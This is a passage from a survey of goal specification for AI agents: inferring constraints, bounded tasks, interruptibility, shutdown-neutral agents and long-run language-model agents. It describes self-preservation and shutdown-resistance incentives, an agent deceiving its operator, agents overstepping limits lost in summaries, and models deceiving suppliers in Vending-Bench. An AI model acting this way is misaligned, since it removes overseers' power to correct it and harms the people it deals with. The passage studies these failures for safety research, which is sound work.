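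Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, warn that folding a constraint into the reward may not keep the agent safe in a new environment. In the example of the cart that carries loads, fast driving earned 2 per step with falls on 3% of steps, and slow driving earned 1 with falls on 1%, so a learned penalty of 60 per fall would make the agent drive slowly. If fast driving later earns 4, the penalty has to exceed 150 to keep it slow, and an agent that still uses 60 will speed up. A limit on the rate of falls would not need to change. Hugessen and colleagues had already noted that a designer can reuse the learned cost as a constraint and search for a new multiplier. This keeps the simpler learning method, but the designer has to remember to treat the cost as a limit afterwards.

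### Learning from failed runs

A failed run can reveal dangers that safe demonstrations don't show because the expert was never tempted to approach them. *TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) uses failed runs to find traps, defined as states from which the agent can no longer reach its goal. The paper's example is a robot that has pushed an object off the table. The environment gives no penalty for this, so the agent has to work out which moment ruined the attempt.

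Their method assumes that later states matter more. In a run of $T$ steps, the state at step $t$ gets the weight

$$w(t) = 1 - (1 - p)^{t}$$

where $p = (e^{\alpha t}-1)/(e^{\alpha T}-1)$ rises from 0 at the start of the run to 1 at the end, and $\alpha$ controls how sharply it rises. With $T = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the weights at steps 2, 5 and 8 are 0.02, 0.33 and 0.97. A neural network learns to predict $+w(t)$ for states in successful runs and $-w(t)$ for states in failed ones, and its output becomes the agent's reward. If successful and failed runs share their early states, the labels there are small and roughly cancel.

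In a maze with hidden traps and a randomly placed goal, the method earned an average return of 201, compared with 114 for the best of six other methods. It also found shortcuts that were missing from the demonstrations. However, people supply only the successful runs, so the agent learns about traps by falling into them during training.

Li and colleagues also assume that every failed run ends in a trap, so harmless states get a negative reward when a run fails because time ran out. For continuing tasks, they cut the stream into runs of fixed length and call a run successful if its total reward is high enough. An upright pole would then get a label near 0 at the start of a successful run and near 1 at the end, although the state is the same. The network can only average these labels, so the time weighting that helps with achievement goals has little meaning for a maintenance goal.

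### Learning from interruptions

A passenger who tells a self-driving car to pull over reveals a preference without having to explain it. The complaint may concern the last ten minutes rather than the last manoeuvre. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, therefore assume that each action has a hidden cost and that costs accumulate. If the total so far is $C$, the probability of an interruption at the next step is

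$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(C-b)}}$$

where $b$ stands for the person's patience. If $b$ is 6 and each annoyance costs 2, the probability is 0.25% with no annoyances, 12% after two and 50% after three. The agent estimates the costs that best explain when interruptions happened and when they didn't. Every uninterrupted step therefore provides some evidence too. The agent then keeps track of its estimated total and discounts future reward by the probability of an interruption.

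Five people watched recordings of a simulated car and marked where they would have stopped it because of "continual discomfort". A model trained on their 512 stops then interrupted the learning agent. An agent that ignored the interruptions scored 4.9, one with a fixed penalty for each interruption scored 7.4, and one that learned the hidden costs scored 8.3. Also subtracting the estimated costs from the reward raised the score to 11.8. Scores varied by about 1.5 between runs, so the gap between 7.4 and 8.3 is weak evidence that learning the costs works better than a fixed penalty.

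These scores measure driving reward, not comfort. The agent tries not to annoy people only because an interruption ends its reward, so it learns how much annoyance they will tolerate. The simulated passenger also forgets each annoyance after 30 decisions, which gives the agent a reason to space annoyances out.

Treating an interruption as a termination can also make an agent too averse to being interrupted. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026), an expert could trigger an emergency stop while a robot policy was being refined. When the algorithm counted each stop as a termination, the policy learned to put avoiding stops ahead of completing the task, and its success rate collapsed, even when the reward contained no penalty for stops. The paper's remedy is to treat the stop like a time limit, so that the expert's disapproval affects learning only through a separate reward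 whose size the designer can control.

### What people have left intact

People also leave evidence in the state of their surroundings. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, imagine a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. Its owner, Alice, has told it which door to go to but hasn't mentioned the vase. If Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still whole, she has probably been taking care not to break it.

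Their algorithm considers how Alice could have acted before the robot arrived, looks for the reward that makes the present state most likely, and adds it to the reward for the robot's own task. They compared it with two simpler rules, one penalising any departure from the present state and the other penalising actions that make states unreachable. All three protected the vase. When the room also contained a moving toy train, the rule against departing from the present state made the robot break the train at once to keep the train's position from changing.

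In a harder version, the train stopped for good unless someone gave it a new battery in time. The robot's instructions mentioned only the door. One of two batteries was gone and the train was running, so the algorithm inferred a maintenance goal, that Alice wanted the train to keep running. The robot delivered the other battery before the train stopped. Both simpler rules failed because they counted using up a battery as damage.

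The evidence again depends on what Alice had a chance to do. When the robot knew that her route had never passed near a certain vase, it inferred nothing about that vase and walked over it. When it didn't know where she had started, it also considered routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase, so it left the vase alone. If the robot assumes that Alice has been there longer than she has, it still infers correctly what to avoid, but it underestimates how much she valued what she was working towards. For example, two apples in a basket suggest little interest in apples if the robot assumes she had 100 steps to pick them.

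People may also depend on conditions they did nothing to preserve. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which their algorithm would not identify as something people want. The algorithm also needs a complete model of the environment and a hand-written list of relevant features. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced both with learned components, and their agent reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot of the robot.

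### Inferring a formula

Neither a list of forbidden states nor a cost for each state can express "do this before that". Scobee and Sastry describe a 2018 method by Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues that calculates the probability that an expert is trying to satisfy a given true-or-false specification, which can include the order of events.

The same reasoning can separate some of the goals for the pole. Suppose random pushing keeps the pole up for 50 steps in 1% of attempts, while the expert succeeds every time. If the expert's goal is "up for all 50 steps", each demonstration is 100 times as likely as under random pushing. The goal "up at some step" makes the demonstrations no more likely than random pushing does, because every attempt starts upright. But "up at the end" makes them almost as likely as "up for all 50 steps" does, since a pole that has fallen rarely comes back up by chance.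 To separate these two goals, the agent needs to see what the expert does after a fall, and a good expert seldom lets the pole fall.

An instruction in plain language can be ambiguous in the same way. "Keep the pole up" fits both the strict sense of "maintain" and the tolerant one, which allows repairs. Translating the instruction into a formula requires choosing one sense, and the sentence alone doesn't determine which.

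### Missed constraints and invented ones

An agent can do harm if it misses a constraint, and it can't do some useful work if it infers a constraint that doesn't exist. In Scobee and Sastry's method, lowering the threshold reduces the number of missed constraints but adds more false ones.

Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator can also push an agent towards one of the errors. Someone with slow reactions may let the pole sway because they can't hold it still. If the robot assumes they could have held it still, it concludes they don't mind the swaying. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) tested this in simulations that included pole balancing. Robots that overestimated what the person could have done sought risk, and robots that underestimated it avoided risk.

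An agent that tracks its uncertainty can weigh the two errors case by case. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that, for soft constraints, the network's output can serve as an estimate of the probability that a run is acceptable. Suppose a shortcut would save the agent 1,000 over its working life, but has a 5% chance of being forbidden, in which case using it does 100,000 of harm. The expected value of using it is 0.95 × 1,000 − 0.05 × 100,000 = −4,050, so the agent should avoid it even though it is probably harmless.

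Asking is better than either using the shortcut or avoiding it. If a person can say for certain whether the shortcut is allowed, the agent gains 1,000 with 95% probability and loses nothing otherwise, so the answer is worth 950. If the chance that the shortcut is forbidden were only 0.5%, using it would be better than avoiding it, but an answer would still be worth 500 because it removes the remaining risk. One answer about a constraint can also settle many later decisions, whereas a mentor who recommends an action helps mainly in similar situations.

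Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot ask the person when the inferred goals conflict with the stated ones. Their robot adds the two rewards, using a weight the designer has to choose. It could instead tell Alice that the direct route to the door would break a vase she seems to care about. In the pole task, the agent could usefully ask whether to swing the pole back up after a fall or stop and call someone.

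Questions help only with possibilities the agent has already considered. A robot whose list of features doesn't include vases has no reason to ask about them. A network can also give wrong predictions with high confidence in states unlike any in its training data. More varied demonstrations, from people with different routes and equipment, would help with both problems, but they can't reveal a danger that none of those people had a reason to avoid.

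## Does a goal that can be finished make an agent safer?

No specification will cover every danger, so it matters how long and how hard an agent pursues its goal. An agent that stops after ten minutes has fewer chances to do unforeseen harm than one that runs for ten years. Designers might therefore prefer goals that an agent can finish.

### The case for bounded tasks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, uses the word *task* for a goal that takes only a limited amount of space, time and effort to achieve fully. "Make as many paperclips as possible" is not a task, because it covers every paperclip anywhere, now or later, and more effort always gives a better result. "Fill this cauldron by one o'clock" looks like a task.

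The argument concerns AI systems far more capable than a pole balancer. It compares a system that carries out a series of limited orders with one that pursues long-term aims on its own. Limited orders have three advantages:

- **Supervision.** The system can ask its users questions before and during each job.
- **Limited ability.** Designers can restrict the system to the abilities its jobs require. A system with an open-ended aim has a reason to improve itself as far as it can.
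- **Simpler instructions.** Designers have to describe what it means to do one job safely, which is hard but probably easier than describing everything people value.

The main drawback is that users keep choosing what orders to give, and a powerful, obedient system may tempt them to misuse it for as long as they have it.

### Why the broomstick keeps pouring

Yudkowsky also gave the main objection. In Disney's "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and it keeps adding water until the workshop floods. Suppose the broomstick receives a utility of 1 if the cauldron is full at one o'clock and 0 otherwise. No outcome has a higher utility than a full cauldron, so it might seem that the broomstick should stop once the cauldron looks full.

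But an agent that maximises expected utility compares probabilities, and it can never be quite certain. Its camera may be faulty, or its memory may be wrong. If each extra bucket removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt, the calculation goes like this:

| Extra buckets so far | Probability that the cauldron is full | Gain from one more bucket |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.0009 |
| 1 | 0.9999 | 0.00009 |
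| 2 | 0.99999 | 0.000009 |

The gains shrink but never reach zero, and nothing else counts towards the utility, so the broomstick keeps pouring for as long as it can.

A goal can be finished without the agent ever being sure of it. This is consistent with the earlier result that a finite record can confirm an "eventually" goal, because the observer in that result sees the true state at each step, whereas the broomstick has only camera images.

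Penalizing effort helps. If the penalty is 0.0001 per bucket, the broomstick pours one more and stops, because the next would gain only 0.00009. But the designer has to set a penalty for everything the agent might do, and an action that takes the agent little effort may do a lot of damage.

Another remedy is to change the decision rule so that the agent accepts any policy with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron. Once it finds a policy with a 99.9% chance, it can stop, since it no longer has a reason to look for a better one. However, the rule also accepts flooding the workshop, which has a 99.999% chance of filling the cauldron. The threshold removes the pressure towards excess but doesn't forbid it, so the designer still needs something that rules out needless effort and side effects. A deadline doesn't do this either, because it only sets the time by which the cauldron must be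 full and doesn't limit what the agent may do afterwards. Every part of the agent also needs a bounded goal, because a subroutine that improves memory efficiency "as far as possible" has an open-ended goal even if the agent as a whole doesn't.

### What changes when the cauldron must stay full

Suppose the order is to keep the cauldron full for ten years. The broomstick now has to consider what could go wrong on each of 3,650 days. If the cauldron stays full with probability 0.999 per day, the chance of ten years without a failure is $0.999^{3650}$, or 2.6%. At 0.9999 per day it is 69%. Improving from 0.999 to 0.9999 therefore raises the probability of success by about 0.67, over 700 times the 0.0009 gained when the cauldron had to be full only once. A penalty on effort that stopped the pouring may not stop the broomstick from building a lid, storing water and keeping people away.

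The threshold also works less well. A 95% chance of ten years without a failure allows a daily risk of only about 1 in 71,000, so the agent may need heavy protection just to reach an acceptable policy. If the order has no end date, no constant daily risk above zero is low enough, as with the limit on the chance of ever falling, and the agent has to keep lowering the risk forever. The designer can avoid this by counting success only over a limited period, which makes the goal long but finite.

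The agent also has a reason to protect itself. If nobody else will top up the cauldron, the water will probably run low while the broomstick is switched off. An agent with an achievement goal has the same reason to stay on until it has finished. After that, its only reason to stay on is any remaining doubt about whether it has finished. With a maintenance goal, the reason lasts as long as the goal does, much as a positive reward on every step gives an agent a continuing reason to survive.

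The designer could write the shutdown into the goal, as in "Keep the cauldron full until someone releases you." If release counts as success, the agent's surest way to succeed is to get released at once, because every further day brings some risk of failure. If release counts as failure, the agent has a reason to prevent it. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) describes two theorems that generalize this dilemma. They show that, under conditions that seem innocuous, an agent will seldom be exactly neutral about when it is shut down. Even if the agent values a short run and a long run equally, a slight improvement to either makes the agent prefer it. Language models have already resisted shutdown in some tests.

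### Does a target range remove the incentive?

Living things maintain many conditions without trying to maximise any of them. A body, for example, can be harmed by being too hot or too cold. Pihlakas and Three Laws (2025) argue in a forum post, *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, that designers should give AI systems goals of this kind, which they call *homeostatic*. Each quantity has a target range, and the agent is penalised for going above it as well as below it.

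Pihlakas and Three Laws recommend giving an agent several goals at once, each to keep a quantity near a target, and penalizing it by the sum of the squared distances from the targets. Being 3 units off on one quantity then adds 9 to the penalty, while being 1 unit off on each of three quantities adds 3, so the agent has a reason to correct the largest deviation first. When every quantity is in range, the agent can stop acting. They expect such agents to behave more like agents with bounded tasks and to accept interruption more readily.

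A target range removes the gain from having more of something. A homeostatic broomstick wouldn't flood the workshop, because a flood is further from the target than a full cauldron. But the agent may still gain by making it more certain that the level will stay in range, and it would then put extra effort into better sensors, spare pumps and guards.

Pihlakas and Three Laws anticipate a version of this problem. An agent with too strong a safety goal might spend everything it has on checking that it is safe, so they propose that the value of safety measures should diminish too. They also expect the other goals to hold each one in check. An example shows how far this works. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each day that an accident leaves the water level 10 units off target, for a penalty of 100. A safeguard would cut this chance to 1 in 10,000 and reduce the expected penalty by 0.09 per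 day. It requires $e$ units of energy above the energy target, which adds a penalty of $e^2$.

| How long the goal lasts | How often the agent pays for the safeguard | Most energy worth spending |
|---|---|---|
| one day | once | 0.3 units |
| ten years | every day | 0.3 units per day |
| ten years | once | 18 units |
| forever, scored by average reward | once | no limit |

Competing goals therefore limit ongoing expenses well. They limit a one-off investment, such as a wall, much less, because its benefits last as long as the goal. Under average reward, they don't limit it at all, because average reward ignores any finite loss. A discount factor of 0.99 per day would bring the limit on a one-off investment back down to 3 units.

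A reader of the post raised another objection, about an agent that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and dislikes effort, so it doesn't build a fortress around the bin. The agent could instead rent a server and run a copy of itself that doesn't dislike effort. The copy would build the fortress, and the original would have done very little work.

Pihlakas replied that the original agent remains responsible for what its copy does, and that a properly built copy would respect the original's other goals. Pihlakas added that an order for 100 paperclips needn't include guarding them afterwards, since someone may be about to collect them. That last point holds for an achievement goal, but not when the agent's job is to guard the condition. The rest of the reply depends on the other goals covering whatever a fortress would harm, which brings back the problem of incomplete lists. Pihlakas accepts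 that homeostatic goals are not enough on their own, and considers them one of several properties a safe agent needs.

### An episode that ends when the door opens

Another approach leaves the agent a maximiser but limits which rewards count. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent called Boxed Myopic AI, which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. When the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps give a reward of 0. If the operator never presses the button, a time limit ends the episode.

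The agent tries to maximise only the current episode's reward. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until all of that episode's rewards are fixed. Power over the outside world therefore can't help the agent increase that reward, however capable it is.

This argument has a gap. The computer stores the rewards in its memory, and the agent might suppose that its reward is whatever number the memory holds, which someone could alter after the door opens. If nobody has tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits all the agent's experience as well as the correct one does. An agent that accepted this hypothesis would have a reason to trick the operator into having the memory altered.

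Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent initially favour world models that use less memory. The agent plans with the model it considers most probable. Each model's initial weight includes a factor $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the number of memory cells the model uses to simulate events during an episode and $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 1/2$, ten extra cells divide the weight by 1,024. A model in which outside events affect the current rewards should need more memory, because it has to simulate the outside world as well as the room.

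They call a model *benign* if the episode's rewards do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. Their theorem concerns the probability that, from some episode onwards, the agent always plans with a benign model. This probability approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0. The proof needs these assumptions:

- The true world is among the models the agent considers, and the policy of its human mentor is among the policies it considers. (The mentor takes over for whole episodes when the agent expects to learn a lot from them.)
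- Any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory than the true one.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm.

The agent cannot be run in practice, because the requirement to include the true world means it would have to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. The evidence for the memory assumption is indirect. Among agents with above-median scores on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. The theorem also applies only in the long run. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent should learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

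The agent still has a reason to keep the operator inside the room until the time limit, because it loses reward if the operator leaves early. It also has a reason to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues think people can correct this kind of deception by trial and error, for example by asking the agent in the next episode for the best case against its own proposal.

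This design can't directly perform a task that never stops. It could write a plan for running a chemical plant, for the operator to carry out after leaving, but the operator has to reward the plan before anyone knows how well it works. If the plant were in the room, the agent would maintain it only until the end of the episode. Similarly, an agent balancing a pole would have no reason to stop the pole from falling one step after the time limit. The hopping robot that could see its remaining time behaved this way when it threw itself forward at the end. The operator would have to reward the agent for leaving the pole upright and steady, then start a new episode immediately.

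### Aiming at a value instead of a maximum

An agent could also aim for a particular value. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) replace the reward with one or more measured quantities that the agent does not try to maximise. The user states an *aspiration*, a set of acceptable values for the expected totals of these quantities. For example, the user might ask the agent to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each.

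With a single quantity and a single target, the method works roughly as follows:

1. Using a model of the environment, the agent works out the range of expected totals it could still reach after each action.
2. It gives each action a target of its own, which lies within that action's range and is as close as possible to the current target.
3. It chooses among some of the actions at random, with probabilities that make the average of their targets equal the current one.
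4. After seeing the result, it works out a target for the new state and repeats the process.

Suppose the broomstick should bring ten buckets of water. If it takes a vat, it will end up with between 12 and 20, and if it takes a pail, with between 0 and 8. Its target is 12 with the vat and 8 with the pail, the values in each range closest to ten. It tosses a fair coin to choose between them, which makes the expected total ten.

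Pouring one more bucket as a precaution would now be a mistake, because it would push the expected total above the target. But as with a limit on expected cost, runs that miss in opposite directions can offset each other. An agent that brings nothing half the time and 20 buckets the other half meets the same target. Dima and colleagues point out that many policies usually meet an aspiration, which leaves room to choose among them by other criteria. They discuss several criteria that favour cautious behaviour, but these are heuristics, and the guarantee covers only meeting the aspiration.

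The user can also set a target for the probability of success, but this is awkward for maintenance. If the agent may keep the cauldron full for ten years with any probability from 0.95 to 1, it may still build a fortress. A range of 0.95 to 0.96 rules out the fortress as too reliable. But if ordinary care would succeed 99% of the time, this range rules that out too, and the agent would have to let the cauldron run dry on purpose in some runs.

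The guarantee requires a correct model, a reachable target, and a finite environment in which the agent can never return to a state it has left. Balancing a pole doesn't meet the last condition, because the pole keeps returning to nearly the same state. Adding a step counter to the state solves this for a task with a fixed length, since no two steps have the same count. A task that never stops would need infinitely many counts, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. A designer could divide the task into days and set a target for each, but would then have to make sure each day ends in a state from which the next day's target is achievable.

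### Learning as if interruptions will not happen again

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong accept that the agent maximises reward without end and ask how people can interrupt it without teaching it to avoid interruptions. They imagine a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside. The robot may learn to stay inside, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

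Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy instead of an event in its environment. An interruption works much like an option, with its own starting rule and policy, such as "stop all motion". The agent is *safely interruptible* if it still learns the behavior that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Whether an algorithm has this property depends on how it updates its values. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whatever the agent does next, so a forced action doesn't lower its estimate. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the next action the agent takes, including forced ones. In one example with a discount factor of 0.5, a route through a second state is worth 2 and staying put is worth 1.8. If interruptions in the second state are at least 50% likely, the route is worth at most 1.75 to an agent that takes them into account,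 so Sarsa learns to avoid that state. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by updating Sarsa with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

The proofs require the agent to ignore a small share of interruptions, because constant interruptions could keep it from exploring. This share has to shrink slowly. On one schedule it is $c/\log t$ at step $t$, where $c$ is at most 1. With $c = 1$, the agent still ignores about 7% of interruptions after a million steps.

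This design suits a task that never stops. The agent learns from one unbroken stream of discounted reward, and the reward can express a maintenance goal. But the results for Q-learning and Sarsa assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so they don't cover permanent breakdowns.

The method also assumes that an agent should act as if no interruption will come, which is a poor assumption if the condition needs constant attention. Suppose someone switches off a pole-balancing agent at 2:00 every night. The agent should lower the pole gently beforehand, but it will still be balancing it at 1:59. A careful interruption policy could lower the pole before the power goes off, but the agent would not plan its other work around the break. Orseau and Armstrong leave such scheduled interruptions as an open problem that may need a completely different solution.

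Yudkowsky (2017) adds in *Interruptibility* that the method only changes what an agent learns from interruptions that have already happened. It doesn't cover an agent intelligent enough to foresee its first interruption and realise that it must keep running to achieve its goal. Such an agent would also have no reason to preserve the code that makes it interruptible. A maintenance goal gives an agent a reason to keep running.

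### Ignoring how long the run will last

Thornley proposes that an agent that does foresee shutdown should have preferences between runs of the same length but none between runs of different lengths. Here, an agent "prefers" one option to another if it always picks that option, and lacks a preference if it picks at random. A designer can train this lack of preference by giving the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length, while hiding its earlier choices from it. Thornley and co-authors found that this works in simple agents.

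In practice an agent can seldom choose the length of its run. Its actions only make an early or a late shutdown more likely. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent never pays a cost to change those probabilities. An example with a paperclip maker shows what this means:

| Action | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected paperclips |
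|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 90% | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 10% | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because resisting has the higher expected total. Thornley's agent compares the actions separately for each length. Allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip in both cases, so the agent always allows it. This result depends on resistance requiring the agent to give something up, which Thornley expects in almost all situations. An exception is a factory that stands on top of the only off switch. The exception matters for maintenance because a barrier that protects the cauldron may also keep people away from the switch.

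The agent can still give up reward now to get more later, as a maintenance task often requires. But it behaves like a maximiser that is certain it can't affect its chance of shutdown, which makes it reckless. In another example, honest work earns 1 dollar and leaves a 99% chance of earning 100 more, while theft earns 2 dollars and leaves a 1% chance of earning 100 more. The expected totals are 100 dollars for work and 3 dollars for theft, but the agent steals because theft pays one dollar more whether the shutdown comes early or late. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it.

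A subtler weakness is that the agent may make arrangements that depend on later information, such as building a robot that blocks shutdown only if the agent is about to earn a lot. Late shutdowns would then coincide with high earnings. In Thornley's example, the robot raises the expected total for a late shutdown from 2.5 to 3.3 and leaves the total for an early shutdown unchanged, so the agent builds it if it is free but not if it costs one dollar.

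Thornley's proposal can cover a task that never stops, because it counts "the shutdown signal never comes" as one of the possible lengths. The main proof assumes finitely many lengths, but Thornley notes that the proof extends to infinitely many if the scale for each length is chosen carefully. If each length counts 1% less than the one before, the agent acts much like one with a discount factor of 0.99, except that it treats the timing of shutdown as fixed.

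How an agent with a maintenance task responds to being switched off depends heavily on how shutdown is defined. Thornley suggests defining it as the arrival of a particular signal, so that the agent still takes care to avoid accidents. A rubbish-collecting robot, for example, will wait for a gap in the traffic, because a car that crushed it would end its work without sending the signal. But a person who cuts the power would also end its work without sending the signal. The agent may therefore let people switch it off by signal and still use resources to protect its power supply.

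## Do language-model agents hold a condition steady over long runs?

The broomstick and shutdown arguments assume an agent that sticks to its goal for as long as it runs. Many agents now in use run on *language models*, programs that learn to predict text, and these agents don't always stick to their goals. Such an agent receives its goal as written instructions instead of a reward, and a surrounding program calls the model repeatedly. At each *turn*, the model reads the instructions and the record of the run so far, then writes its next action, such as a command to run or an email to send. All this has to fit in the *context window*, the amount of text the model can process at once, measured in *tokens* (words or pieces of words).

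### Completion conditions and standing instructions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepts both terminating goals and continuing tasks. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* documents the `/goal` command, which sets a completion condition. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) describes two commands for recurring work.

| Command | What starts more work | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
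| `/goal` | a turn ends and the condition doesn't hold yet | a second model judges the condition met or impossible, the user clears it, or an error occurs that the user must fix |
| `/loop` | a time interval passes | the user stops it, or Claude decides the work is done |
| `/schedule` | a scheduled time comes | the user turns it off |

Under `/goal`, a second model, by default a small and fast one, decides whether the task is finished, rather than the one doing the work. After each turn, it receives the condition and the conversation so far, and returns "met", "not yet met" or "impossible". These resemble the three verdicts of runtime verification but are less reliable. The second model can't run commands or open files, so it judges only what the agent has put into the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to name a check whose result will appear there, such as a test run, and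 to list anything that must not change. A condition such as "the tests pass and no other test file is modified" then works roughly like an "until" formula.

This command doesn't suit maintenance goals. If the condition is "the tests pass", Claude Code clears the goal the first time they pass, and nothing checks them afterwards. `/loop` fits better. In Anthropic's example, Claude checks a proposed code change every five minutes, answers review comments and fixes failing tests. This is reactive maintenance, except that Claude can also end the loop if it decides the work is done.

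A scheduled routine has no such exit, though it still consists of separate runs. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) observes that deployed agents work within an episode, in which they run for one context window and then stop, and that they rely on the user to carry memory between episodes.

### One quantity in range, then two

An agent can fail to maintain a condition by losing track of it, overshooting it, or stopping too early. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested the homeostatic goals that Pihlakas recommends and found overshooting. It tested only two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini.

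In the simplest version, the model has to keep a level near 100. At each step it replies with a whole number to add, and the level also changes by a random amount between −5 and +3. The model can't subtract, so if the level is too high, it has to add nothing and wait. Each unit added earns 1 point. If the level is more than 10 units off target, the model loses 10 points for every unit of the difference. Its input contains the rules, the current level and the full history of its actions and rewards. Each model had ten runs of 100 steps.

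Both models largely succeeded in holding one level steady. With two independent levels, both sometimes pushed one far past its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini let the second level leave its range at step 10 and later added increasing amounts, until the level was almost 11,000 above target. At step 99 it added 325 units, which earned 325 points and, by the paper's formula, incurred a penalty of about 110,000. In another run, it controlled both levels for about 40 steps before losing control of one. In a third, it waited while an excess fell from 48 to 31, then resumed adding 5 units at a time.

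Runaway behavior lost these models points, so they weren't exploiting a loophole. They also failed at a task where they had to divide ten units per step between two stores with diminishing returns. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the first store from step 11 onwards. By the last step, the same ten units would have earned nearly seven times as much in the second store. An explicit hint to keep the stores balanced improved performance but didn't prevent the failure.

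Pihlakas and Kuriakose annotated the logs by hand. Some runs went well from start to finish, but the paper reports no success rates, so it shows that these failures happen without showing how often.

### Drifting away from an assigned goal

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tests a model that manages a simulated investment fund. Its instructions set one goal, either the highest profit or the lowest carbon emissions, and no stock serves both. The model then receives emails and news articles that push it toward the other goal but never order it to switch.

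*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Over 30 simulated quarters, the share of the money that served the wrong goal stayed at or near zero for every model except the older GPT-4o mini.

Each model then took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had mismanaged for 30 quarters, with the record of those decisions in its context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly made the drift worse. Models that reason at length before they answer resisted the drift better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

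In a harder version, the agent had instructions to minimise emissions for a first phase and then switch to profit. GPT-4o mini ran the fund for the 32 quarters of the first phase and the next ten quarters, and then another model took over. Most models correctly identified profit as the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but they didn't sell the low-emission stocks the fund already held. Only GPT-5.1 consistently brought the share of these stocks down to zero within ten quarters.

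Arike and colleagues had found the same weakness in older models, which drifted more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong stocks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no wrong purchases in 240 runs that involved a switch, but in the hardest conditions it failed to sell some old holdings.

### Keeping the goal but losing the rule

An agent may also keep its goal but lose a limit on how to pursue it. When the record grows too long for the context window, many agents replace it with a summary. In *The Missing Boundary* (2026), agents overstepped their limits in 87% of runs when the summary left those limits out and in 0% when it kept them. In one case, an agent had to restore a failed service. The summary kept the goal and the option of going back to an earlier version, but left out the requirement to wait for the release owner's approval. Putting that requirement back prevented the violation.

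Models can also start breaking a rule that is still in their context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) added ordinary, harmless text to long conversations and checked whether four models still obeyed their instructions. As the text grew, Mistral Large 3, Nemotron Super 120B and Qwen 3.5 397B increasingly broke a prohibition (no bullet points) but almost always obeyed a requirement (begin with the word "STATUS"). The fourth model, Gemma 4 31B, obeyed the prohibition throughout.

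In temporal logic, both instructions, "always a status line" and "never a bullet point", are "always" formulas. They may differ in practice because each status line stays in the record as an example for the model to copy, while omitting a bullet point leaves no such example. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. An operator who checks only for the status line would miss violations of the bullet-point ban.

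An agent can also comply well overall partly because some rules match what it would have done without instructions. *Harness-IF* (2026) scored 12 frontier models on 256 standing rules in coding tasks, and every model did worse on the rules that went against that default.

### Businesses that have to keep running

Running a shop combines several maintenance goals, such as keeping the shelves stocked and the account solvent. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on its final bank balance. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of about $15,500. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that, from a starting balance of $500, GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. So current models can keep a simple business going for a simulated year. Their balances are still far below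 Andon Labs' estimate, reported in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000.

The balance doesn't measure how well the agent kept its agreements. All three models in the September test deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for.

*AutoVend* (2026) compares agents on maintenance more directly. Its agents manage a network of vending machines and pay for every restocking visit. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a rule-based inventory-control program.

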